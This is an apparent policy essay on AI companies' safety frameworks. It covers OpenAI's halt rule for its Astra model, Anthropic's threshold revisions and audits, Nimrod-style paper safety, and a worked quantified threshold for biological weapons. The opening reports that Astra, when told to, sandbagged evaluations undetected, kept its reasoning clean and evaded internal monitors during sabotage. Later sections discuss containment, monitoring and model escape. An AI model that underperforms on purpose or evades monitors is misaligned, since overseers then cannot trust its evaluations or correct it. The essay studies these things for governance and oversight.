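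The most worrying finding, which concerns the second layer of protection, is that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed this on the day of release. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When testers told it to hide what it was doing, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage.

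OpenAI points out that these results mostly come from tests in which people told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. But the monitors are meant for cases where alignment training has failed. A model that behaves better but is also better at hiding could cause fewer small incidents and still be more dangerous on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. The published percentages aren't enough to determine whether this is true of Astra.

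### Whether OpenAI kept its halt rule

OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches the Critical cyber threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. News reports described this rule differently. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required the company to slow development, while Fortune (2026) described a commitment to pause it.

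OpenAI paused the work on Astra that failed to meet the new controls and let the rest continue, including some training. Whether this broke the rule requiring a halt depends partly on when the rule began to apply. It applies to a model that has reached the threshold, and until 1 September OpenAI said only that Astra might have reached it. For a model that OpenAI expects to become Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development but doesn't clearly require a halt. On that reading, OpenAI was free to continue some of the work in August and to restart its largest run four days before it declared Astra Critical.

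That reading is convenient for the company, because a developer could delay a halt by taking longer to classify a model. It also fits badly with the purpose of the threshold, since a model's danger doesn't depend on when a committee classifies it. Anthropic had treated a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4 as enough to apply its full set of protections.

The rule clearly applied from 1 September, which leaves the question of whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then. The framework itself doesn't contain one, since its example safeguards and list of security practices are only for High models. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it hadn't updated it by the time Astra became Critical.

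Before the release, the closest thing to a published Critical standard was a passage in the 1 September announcement. It requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing new attacks on critical systems with Astra, and to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. This is an outcome standard drawn directly from the two routes to harm. But OpenAI doesn't define how robust or rapid the safeguards have to be, so nobody outside the company could use the passage to show that a model falls short.

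It also appeared only two days before the release, after the large run had restarted. OpenAI could have settled on a more exact standard in private, since the rule requires it to specify a standard but doesn't require it to publish one. The company described new security requirements on 7 and 18 August, and it restarted the large run only after putting new requirements in place. If those requirements were the Critical standard, OpenAI could argue that each project was allowed to resume once it met them. The public evidence doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI treated them as that standard.

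OpenAI has a better case if it is judged by what the halt was meant to achieve. During development, the danger is that the model escapes, that somebody steals it, or that more training makes it harder to contain. Isolation, encryption of the model's weights and constant monitoring reduce these dangers, and OpenAI delayed the run most likely to produce a more capable successor. A complete halt would also have stopped the alignment research OpenAI needed to continue safely.

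Writing the standard late had an advantage, because Critical controls fixed in April 2025 would not have reflected what OpenAI learned in July 2026. The disadvantage is that OpenAI chose the controls with a nearly finished product waiting, which is when a company has the strongest reason to find them sufficient. OpenAI could also satisfy its halt rule by specifying a standard, and the rule did not state who had to approve that standard or how demanding it had to be. The separate requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk during development prevents OpenAI from simply writing a short list of controls and continuing, but OpenAI also judges whether that requirement is met.

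OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of its halt rule more closely than its wording. It slowed down and based its precautions on the harm it had named. But readers have to piece together whether the company kept its promise from a series of blog posts, and even then they can't be sure.

### The rewrite that has not appeared

On 18 August, before it had confirmed that Astra was Critical, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explained that models were now approaching or reaching Critical thresholds set in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI wants the new version to combine monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. That would address the gap the July incident exposed, because the current framework requires most safeguards at release.

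On 28 September, OpenAI said in its guidelines on safety cases that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It then published a good deal about safety, but apparently no new framework. The October and early November posts listed on its *Safety* page include revised rules for how models should behave and a tool for stopping AI workloads. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, covers precautions during research, internal use and public release. As of early December 2026, the April 2025 version still seems to be the latest Preparedness Framework.

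OpenAI can run a safe system without an up-to-date document, and some of its newer practices are stricter than anything in the old one. The delay matters more for the thresholds it hasn't reached yet. The framework applies the same halt rule to Critical biological models and to AI that can fully automate AI research, and again sets no Critical standard for them. The work on Astra would help only in part. Isolating a model from the internet makes it harder for it to attack other computers, but wouldn't stop an expert with permission to use the model from asking it to design a new pathogen.

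## How compliance can lose its purpose

A developer can do everything its framework requires and still fail to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. Its staff may treat a test score as if it were the danger. They may write every required document without letting any of them affect a decision, or reword a rule when a model gets close to it. Or the company may hire an auditor who checks that each step took place but not whether it worked. All of this can happen without bad faith. Outsiders see little of how AI companies make decisions, so some of the best evidence of these failures comes from older industries.

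### A score in place of the danger

In February 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its models could automate enough research to cause a catastrophe. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the models. METR (2026) reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because too few people had answered, the answer options were too coarse, and its framing was flawed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

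METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up greatly before it was fully automated. Staff could truthfully say that no model can replace them even if models had already made their research dangerously fast. A survey about replacement would not detect that speed-up, no matter how many people answered it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence gathered after release, including METR's own tests, suggested that the model couldn't do research at that level. The survey was a poor proxy that gave the right answer in this case, but a survey with the same faults might have given the same answer about a more dangerous model.

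Biological tests may have a similar weakness. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that flawed assessments "may create a false sense of security". They think evaluators put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually gain from laboratory work. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. If novices need less hands-on skill than evaluators assume, a model could do badly at coaching them through experiments and still give them enough help. One case involving explosives is weak evidence about viruses, but it is a reason to test the assumption before relying on a model's score.

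### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, was supposed to identify dangers like this one.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), was scathing about the safety case. Haddon-Cave wrote that people had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so work on the safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

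In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how this had happened. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers, who spent four years on it. Very few people at the base that operated the Nimrods knew it existed. When the manufacturers handed it over for approval during a PowerPoint session, 40 percent of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the fatal one.

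No public evidence shows that an AI company has written a required document that had no effect on its decisions. To show this, an outsider would have to know what the company would have decided without the document. But two episodes at Anthropic come fairly close to showing it.

Constantin reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Anthropic published its first Risk Report during these months without considering the platforms as a source of risk. Like the Nimrod's safety case, the report gave reassurance but missed an existing hazard.

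Anthropic, unlike the Ministry of Defence, found the problem before anyone is known to have come to harm. It used a model to search every message people sent in that period. Staff then read the 62 high-risk transcripts that hadn't come from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. In August the company raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

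The other episode concerns the August report itself. Anthropic gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. After 24 minutes, the model called the part it had reviewed candid and largely faithful, but wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that two of them would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report without fully acting on the review, but included the criticisms so that readers could take them into account.

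The comparison with the Nimrod has limits. The aircraft's fatal flaw was decades old, and a careful engineer could have found it. AI developers also have to look for dangers that nobody has seen before, so even excellent paperwork may not be enough. Haddon-Cave's remedy doesn't fully fit AI companies either. He wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with a major role for the crews and mechanics, who know the aircraft best and have the most to lose. AI companies already write their own safety cases, but most of the people who would die in a pandemic don't work for those companies.

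The assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" has a clearer parallel in AI development. A company that has released a dozen models without a disaster may start to treat the next assessment as a formality.

One crash does not show that safety cases usually fail. Wilkinson complained in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that a critique of safety cases gave the Nimrod too much weight, and that published data from places such as the North Sea oil industry did not support its criticism. Haddon-Cave considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. But he also pointed to similar complaints about safety cases on the railways, and the British nuclear regulator, ONR, includes the Nimrod findings in an appendix to its guide for inspectors, so regulators outside the military evidently think safety cases could fail in the same way in their own industries.

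### A rule that moves

In early 2026 Anthropic had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it said that ruling out a crossing was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

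Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. As GovAI explains, the new version of the policy kept only the higher threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and no longer committed the company to the same kind of explanation.

This is the clearest public example of a company changing a rule as its models approached the threshold. The timing may raise suspicion about Anthropic's motive, but it isn't clear evidence of evasion. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold, and its new policy requires regular reports that cover the same danger. It was also rewriting the whole policy at the time.

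The log of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and the company's other announcements show several more revisions.

| Date | Change to the threshold | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own prompts more testing instead of stronger safeguards | At the levels first considered, this ability wouldn't call for ASL-3 |
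| February 2026 | The threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work disappears | Part of a comprehensive rewrite |
| April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress means AI progress overall, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 2026 | For new kinds of weapon, a model must "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, where before it had to "significantly help" attackers | To track the threat model better |
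| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI | The threshold is meant for the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement |

All five changes removed a threshold, weakened its effect or made it harder to reach. But Anthropic also added thresholds in October 2024 and March 2025.

The May revision had the most obvious consequence. According to Constantin, Anthropic's August report said that its models might give relevant attackers significant help with new kinds of weapon but didn't meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz thinks that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that route, because a group might get a weapon another way, such as by using a model that helps several mediocre scientists work better together.

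Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 two days after this revision. The company concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond its most capable existing model, so the release doesn't explain the revision's timing, even though the dates look suspicious.

There is no public evidence that any of these changes led to harm, and some may have improved the policy. A company often learns whether it put a threshold in the right place only when a model approaches it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving it.

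### Audits that stop at the steps

Anthropic's annual outside review covers only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, shared the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and gave its board quarterly updates on possible violations. Anthropic could pass all of these checks even if the report's conclusion was wrong.

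The separate external review of Risk Reports addresses this. Anthropic asks the reviewers whether a report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, which key claims they dispute and how the company could reduce the risk. They also judge whether the company's redactions were justified. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the choice of reviewer.

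In its review of the February report, METR found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Someone checking only procedure could have confirmed that the section existed and that the right executives had approved it without finding this problem. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report, and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

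But Anthropic rarely has to commission this second kind of review, and Constantin reports that the trust didn't request one for the August report. The terms of the annual review are weak, though there is no public case so far of something dangerous passing it.

Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to look at process instead of substance. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors had "tended to chase paper trails". They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. This auditing problem applies to AI better than the rest of the Nimrod story does, because it doesn't depend on the technology. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could have the same limitation, since they check compliance.

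### Rules that make companies plan

Laws that require safety frameworks are a form of management-based regulation, in which the government requires a company to study its own risks and plan how to control them. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish this approach from two more familiar ones, in which the government tells a company which technology to use or what result to achieve.

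One of their examples is food safety. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to detect microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of processing, find where they could control them, set a limit for each of those points, and plan what to do when something exceeded a limit. The plants chose the limits themselves, much as AI companies choose their thresholds.

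Letting companies write their own rules has advantages. Companies usually know their risks and the possible remedies better than an official does, and managers may be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the approach can work well when companies differ a lot and when regulators have trouble monitoring results.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about monitoring, because nobody can observe the pandemics that a safeguard prevented. It meets the other condition less well, since only about a dozen companies publish these frameworks and many of them build similar models. But detailed rules about AI go out of date quickly, which creates a similar problem for regulators.

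Food inspectors can also take samples, and a plant that ships contaminated meat has broken the rules however good its plan was. AI regulators have no equivalent test. They could try to jailbreak a model, which would be useful, but that would test only one safeguard and couldn't measure how likely the model was to contribute to an attack.

Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, found that such strategies can produce good results, but thought the results unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" to make these strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. They may be less effective still for AI, where it is even harder to see whether a plan is working. But environmental regulators can often measure pollution instead, and AI regulators have no equally good alternative. Requiring companies to plan may be the best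 option for now and still not be good enough.

### The case for procedure

Procedures are still worth keeping, because outsiders can often check them without access to secrets. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* used published documents to argue that Anthropic had missed a deadline. The company's policy required a discussion of the risks when it released a significantly more capable model, and its partners appeared to have received Claude Mythos Preview well before 7 April 2026. A commenter on the post questioned whether the rule covered a release to a few partners. They could argue about this in public because the dispute was over a date and the meaning of one clause. A promise to be open about risks would have been too vague to dispute in the same way.

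People who disagree about AI can also accept the same procedures, as Karnofsky argued of if-then commitments. And a court can enforce a specific promise more easily than a vague one.

A fixed rule also leaves less room for convenient judgement. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because they should expect to rationalise when they are in a hurry to release something. Mowshowitz would let them loosen a rule on good evidence, but would set a much higher bar for doing so than companies do now, especially when a model is about to trigger the rule. Companies would sometimes take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, but this seems acceptable if it means they follow the rule when it's inconvenient.

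Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to review the previous one and discuss noteworthy changes in its safeguards. Even a dull procedure like this can turn up something important, such as the August report's correction about the filters, though Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic disclosed more than it had to.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy shows the value and limits of exact rules. The company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late because staff were improving the methods. The delay broke an exact rule but probably made the tests better. Anthropic also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step. That lapse could have made a dangerous model look safe, although Anthropic thought this unlikely. An auditor who only counted violations would have given the two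 lapses equal weight.

### When a purpose has no procedure

Suppose a company's only rule is to make sure AI benefits humanity. Its new model has done worryingly well on a test of biological knowledge. One executive wants to delay the release because a pandemic would be terrible for humanity. Another wants to go ahead because the revenue will pay for safety research, and because a less careful competitor will otherwise take the customers. Both are following the rule, so it can't settle the disagreement, and the decision will probably go to whoever has more power in the company.

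The exception for reckless competitors in Anthropic's policy shows how an argument from purpose can expand to cover more cases. GovAI traces how the exception became the policy's starting point over three versions, in less than two and a half years. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it consider weaker safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In the third, Anthropic starts with more modest commitments and adds stronger ones if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

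Each step had a sensible argument behind it, since a company that cares about total danger can't ignore its competitors. But a reader of the 2023 policy could not have predicted where those arguments would lead.

A purpose can also be neglected without anyone arguing against it. Presumably everyone at the Ministry of Defence wanted the Nimrod crews to return safely, but a former senior officer told the Nimrod Review that people who wanted to get ahead once had to be on top of airworthiness, and that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget". When money is short, a manager can pay a little less attention to safety each month without it showing in the records, whereas dropping a required inspection at least leaves a gap.

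### How an outsider could tell the difference

Outsiders may struggle to tell a company that follows empty procedures from one that makes up its rules as it goes, because both publish reassuring documents. Stelling and colleagues' scores don't distinguish between the two, since they measure what companies have written, not how they behave.

A reviewer can check whether someone with the published policy and the test results could have predicted the company's decision. If not, the company is probably relying on a general purpose and its own judgement. If the decision was predictable but nobody can explain how the required steps would prevent the harm, the procedure has probably lost its purpose. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* recommends looking for "clear causal pathways" from the parts of a framework to its aim of keeping risk acceptable, and then asking what evidence supports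 them.

Another sign is whether the safety paperwork ever reports problems. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases were written to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of to find what might make it unsafe, so he wanted to rename them "risk cases". Sujan (2016) similarly suggests that hospitals might benefit more from using safety cases to set out their risks than from using them to prove to a regulator that the risks are acceptable. At an AI company, an outsider could look for a finding whose result was unwelcome to the company, such as a delayed release or a worse rating. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra and Anthropic's correction of its February report are both examples.

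Changes to the rules are especially informative if the company logs and explains them. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, along with a record of what changed. The log for the Claude Opus 4.6 *System Card* (2026) records the addition of a single word. Anthropic had described a promise as covering "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, then added "frontier" before "models" to match the promise's original wording. The word narrows the promise, but readers can check the change against the original.

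A change log is much less useful without reasons. For its July revision, Anthropic described the case it had been discussing and explained why it shouldn't count, so readers can disagree with the argument. For the May revision, it wrote only that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern", which a company could write about almost any change. GovAI also found no explanation in the third version of the policy for removing nuclear and radiological risks.

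Another useful test is what a company does when a rule's wording doesn't match the danger. Mowshowitz expects leading companies to find a way around a threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly, and to take precautions when a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed it. A company that does both is following the threshold's purpose, at least as it understands it, but one that only finds ways around thresholds is probably using the purpose as an excuse.

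Redactions make all these signs harder to interpret, because the missing passages may explain them. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team all the redacted text and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. The public could then find out whether someone outside the company had read the redacted passages and objected, even without seeing them.

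## How a threshold tied to its purpose could be written

Outsiders could judge a company's decisions more easily if each threshold came with its purpose attached. A complete rule would state:

- the harm it exists to prevent, and how large that harm has to be
- who or what could cause the harm
- the capability that would make the difference
- how much extra risk is tolerable
- the result that safeguards must achieve
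- the evidence the developer needs before relying on those safeguards
- who judges the evidence
- what would show that the rule is failing

For biological weapons, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already name a harm, an actor and a capability, at least roughly, but they don't say what level of risk they would tolerate.

Signs of failure are easy to leave out because people tend to wait for the disaster itself. At the dam with the red line at forty metres, the engineers assumed that the lake would rise by at most two metres after the gates opened. If a keeper opens them at 39 metres and the lake rises 2.5 metres to 41.5, the town stays dry, but the engineers now know that forty metres is too late. A developer can learn from near misses in the same way if it has written down its assumptions.

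### From a tolerance to two measurements

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn a tolerated level of risk into numbers its staff can measure. It comes from SaferAI, the nonprofit that later scored the twelve company frameworks.

The developer first sets its tolerance, preferably as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. If the severity is hard to measure, the developer can describe a scenario and limit its probability instead. One of the paper's examples is a chance of no more than 10 percent per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

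Developers can't measure such a probability directly, so they translate it into two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the danger, usually a measure of capability, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by counting the conversations per month in which a user gets past them. Developers then set the level the safeguards must reach once a model reaches a certain score on the risk indicator. If the safeguards can't reach that level, development stops until they can.

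Any two of risk tolerance, model capability and safeguards determine the third. A developer that knows its tolerance and the best safeguards it can build can work out how capable its model can be without exceeding that tolerance. Campos and his co-authors expect developers to usually be in this position, because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks.

To connect a test score to a danger, the developer needs a risk model, which is a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen, with an estimated probability for each step. Many of these estimates would come from experts. A panel might decide which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points, and those tasks would become the test. The experts would agree on what a score means before anyone saw one, whereas companies often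 start with an existing test and then argue about what a high score means.

Campos and colleagues give an invented example of a complete pair. If a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, its developer must maintain security level 3 on RAND's scale to keep the annual risk of a certain amount of economic damage under 1 percent. The paper gives the amount as "below $500M" but presumably means above $500M. The required security protects the model's weights from theft but wouldn't stop a criminal from misusing the model through an ordinary account. The paper calls for separate indicators for theft and misuse, and a real rule about cyberattacks would need both.

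The developer would also watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more, or new software that makes existing models more capable. A model that was safe enough in January could therefore cross a threshold in June without changing.

Campos and his co-authors compare the tolerance to a budget. A developer that wanted to build excellent coding models might let more of its total risk come from cyberattacks, but it would then have to accept less risk from other sources. They want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

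The risk model is the weak point. The paper concedes that the field lacks a detailed understanding of how AI would cause these harms in the real world, and that current methods can't rigorously show that a given level of control keeps the risk below the tolerance.

### The novice threshold, rewritten

Here is how the novice threshold that OpenAI and Anthropic share might read for biological weapons if it included every part. The attacker's budget and deadline come from Karnofsky's sample commitment, and the other numbers are invented.

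> 1. This rule exists to prevent biological attacks that kill 1,000 people or more.
> 2. It covers attacks by individuals and small groups with a basic scientific education, $50,000 and six months, but no expertise in biological weapons.
> 3. It applies to any model that would add more risk than clause 4 allows if it had no safeguards and were combined with other tools these people could get. The developer will assume that a model would do so once it passes written tests of laboratory problem-solving that specialists have chosen.
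> 4. The model may add no more than 0.01 successful attacks per year to the number expected without it.
> 5. The safeguards may fail in no more than 3.3 percent of attempts. An attempt is everything one person or group does to get the model's help.
> 6. Before release, skilled testers who know how the safeguards work must make 90 independent attempts to get that help, and every attempt must fail.
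> 7. A reviewer whom the developer cannot dismiss will decide whether this evidence is good enough.
> 8. The developer will restrict the model and recalculate these limits if, in a year, it detects more than 20 attempts or three attempts get past the safeguards.

The words "combined with other tools" cover a model that can guide a novice to a pathogen only with the help of another company's biology program. If a case arises that the rule doesn't mention, such as an AI agent that starts work on a weapon without any human asking it to, readers can tell from the opening clause that the rule has become too narrow.

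### Where 3.3 percent comes from

Suppose 20 groups of this kind try to carry out an attack each year, and 0.5 percent of them would succeed without the model. That gives 20 × 0.005, or 0.1 successful attacks per year, which is one per decade. An unprotected model raises the success rate to 2 percent and the number of attacks to 0.4 per year, an increase of 0.3. The rule tolerates an increase of only 0.01, or one extra attack per century. So the share of attempts in which the safeguards may fail is at most:

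> 0.01 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.033, or about 3.3 percent

This calculation requires a stated tolerance. Under this rule, a company whose safeguards stop 90 percent of would-be attackers would still add 0.03 attacks per year, three times the limit.

The tolerance also determines where the capability threshold belongs. With 20 attempts per year, an unprotected model would use up the whole allowance by raising the success rate from 0.5 percent to 0.55 percent. No practical laboratory trial could detect such a small difference. The rule therefore uses written tests that a model is likely to pass well before it becomes dangerous, and requires developers to treat a model that passes as if it were dangerous, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

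Safeguards that only just met the standard would fail at least once in about half of all years, so a single failure wouldn't prove that they were worse than the developer thought. With such safeguards, three failures in 20 attempts would happen in only about 3 percent of years, so three is a reasonable point to stop trusting the developer's estimate.

### How far off the answer could be

The permitted failure rate depends heavily on how many people try to make biological weapons each year and on how much a model would help them. Nobody knows the first number or has a reliable figure for the second.

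| Attempts per year | Success rate with an unprotected model | Extra attacks per year without safeguards | Highest permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 0.03 | 33% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.3 | 3.3% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 2% | 3 | 0.33% |
| 200 | 5% | 9 | 0.11% |

If a company designs its safeguards for 20 attempts and there are actually 200, a failure rate of 3.3 percent adds 0.1 attacks per year, or one per decade. This is ten times what the company meant to allow.

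The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't change how many people try. Suppose ten more groups try each year because of the model's reputation, and the safeguards stop all of them from getting any help. These groups would still succeed 0.5 percent of the time by other means, adding 0.05 attacks per year, which is five times the limit.

The limit also applies to whole attempts, not single requests. If an attacker could send 500 requests and needed only one dangerous answer, a filter would meet the limit only if it failed on fewer than about one request in 15,000. A company therefore can't show that it complies just by reporting that its model refuses 97 percent of dangerous requests.

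Stricter limits also take more testing to verify. If 90 independent attempts all fail, testers can be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below 3.3 percent. To show that it is below 0.33 percent, they would need about 900 attempts, all of them failures. If each attempt took one tester a week, a team of ten would need nine weeks for 90 attempts and 90 weeks for 900, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model. The testers might also share habits that make them miss a method a real attacker would think of.

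Even with this much uncertainty, the tolerance is useful because it shows people what to do with new information. If a police investigation suggests the number of attempts is closer to 200 per year, anyone can recalculate the limit and see that the safeguards are no longer good enough. A company that had promised only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk could conclude from the same findings that nothing needed to change.

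### What aircraft and reactors have that AI lacks

Campos and colleagues calculate that the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours equals one in 114,155 years of continuous flight. No manufacturer could test a new design for that long. Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with accidents they expect less than once in a plant's lifetime.

Both industries get around this problem by calculating the chance of a rare accident from failures that are common enough to measure. They use event trees, which start from a fault and follow its possible consequences, and fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor needs at least one of two pumps to stay cool, and each pump fails to start once in every 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail once in every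 million attempts. Engineers can measure the failure rate of a single pump by testing, then calculate how often both would fail without having to wait for it to happen.

They can do this because they have records of many similar pumps that wear out in much the same way each year. When an aircraft crashes, investigators recover the parts and find out which one broke. AI developers have hardly any catastrophes to learn from, and they replace their models within months. The people trying to defeat a safeguard also change their methods when one stops working.

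Assuming that safeguards fail independently is a particular problem. A company with two filters, each of which misses one attack in 1,000, might claim that only one in a million gets past both. But if the same jailbreak defeats both filters, the true figure could be close to one in 1,000. Reactors have this weakness too, since a flood can disable two pumps at once, but their engineers can identify the sources of flooding in advance.

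Older industries also show that a regulator can use a numerical target without making every decision depend on it. Koessler and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators use risk limits to work out which safety measures are adequate. Regulators can also protect some people more than others. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits on the risk to vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A limit for AI could similarly be stricter for people who bear the risk of a model and get little benefit from it.

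AI developers would struggle to meet a target as strict as the ones in these industries. The invented tolerance of 0.01 attacks per year is 100,000 times looser than the one-in-ten-million figure Buhl and colleagues used to illustrate their safety case. Under the stricter figure, safeguards in the novice example could fail in only about one attempt in three million, and testers would need around nine million attempts without a failure to show this. For now, a developer with a model this capable would have to admit that it accepts a much higher risk, find a much stronger kind of evidence, or keep the model from the public.

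### The claim a safety case would have to support

A developer could present its evidence as a safety case. OpenAI's guidelines from September 2026 describe one for training, when the main danger comes from the model itself rather than from its users. OpenAI says safety cases are hard to make rigorous because of the "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of capability.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines by 卜, describes three layers of protection that the argument should cover. The first is alignment training, in which staff look for flawed exercises that reward the model for cheating and track whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second is containment, which includes several layers of security around the model's environment, continual attempts to break them, and records that nobody can alter. The third is monitoring, in which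 the training run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time.

A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. This report is close to the "risk case" that Haddon-Cave wanted for military aircraft. The training team has to answer the report before senior leaders review the case. The reviewers include the chief scientist, the head of safety, and the head or a vice president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.

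According to 卜, auditors must have enough access to check the argument. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause every training run that depends on it. In the novice rule, the clause about detecting too many attempts or failures serves the same purpose. The leader of a run is also personally responsible for the safety case, and the company considers this in performance reviews.

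These are good procedures, and the dissent report and individual vetoes make it harder for a group to talk itself into going ahead. But people also need to know what the argument has to prove. Buhl and colleagues treat the claim that a system is "safe enough" as equivalent to the claim that it does not pose unacceptable risk. For a training run, the full claim might be:

> Until the next review, there is less than a one in 100,000 chance that this run leads to severe harm because the model escapes, somebody steals it or it sabotages its successors.

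The figure is again invented, and 卜 reports no limit in the guidelines. Without one, a dissenter could estimate the risk at one in 1,000 in the dissent report, the training team could agree, and the reviewers would still have nothing to compare it with. Each reviewer would have to decide alone whether that risk was acceptable, and one might veto a run that another would have approved.

A limit would also show how much each layer has to contribute. If a model had a one in 100 chance of learning to attempt an escape, containment and monitoring together would have to stop at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts. Assuming that the layers were independent would again be risky, because a model that misbehaves less often may also be harder to monitor, as Astra was.

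In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. Results like these could support a safety case, on the assumption that the larger run would go much like the smaller ones. Emergent complexity makes that assumption doubtful, so the safety case should include it explicitly and list the early observations during the large run that would contradict it.

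### False precision

A limit of 3.3 percent depends on a guess about how many people want to commit mass murder, but it looks carefully measured. Managers may trust such a number more than they should, whereas readers can at least see that a vague word is vague.

A developer can reduce this problem by publishing the range behind each estimate and checking whether the decision changes within it. In the novice example, suppose the true number of attempts is between 20 and 200. Safeguards that fail 10 percent of the time add between 0.03 and 0.3 attacks per year, which is too many in either case. Safeguards that fail 0.1 percent of the time add between 0.0003 and 0.003, which is acceptable in either case. The decision could depend on which guess is right only for safeguards between these two, such as ones that fail 1 percent of the time. The developer would then have to find better evidence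 or assume the higher number.

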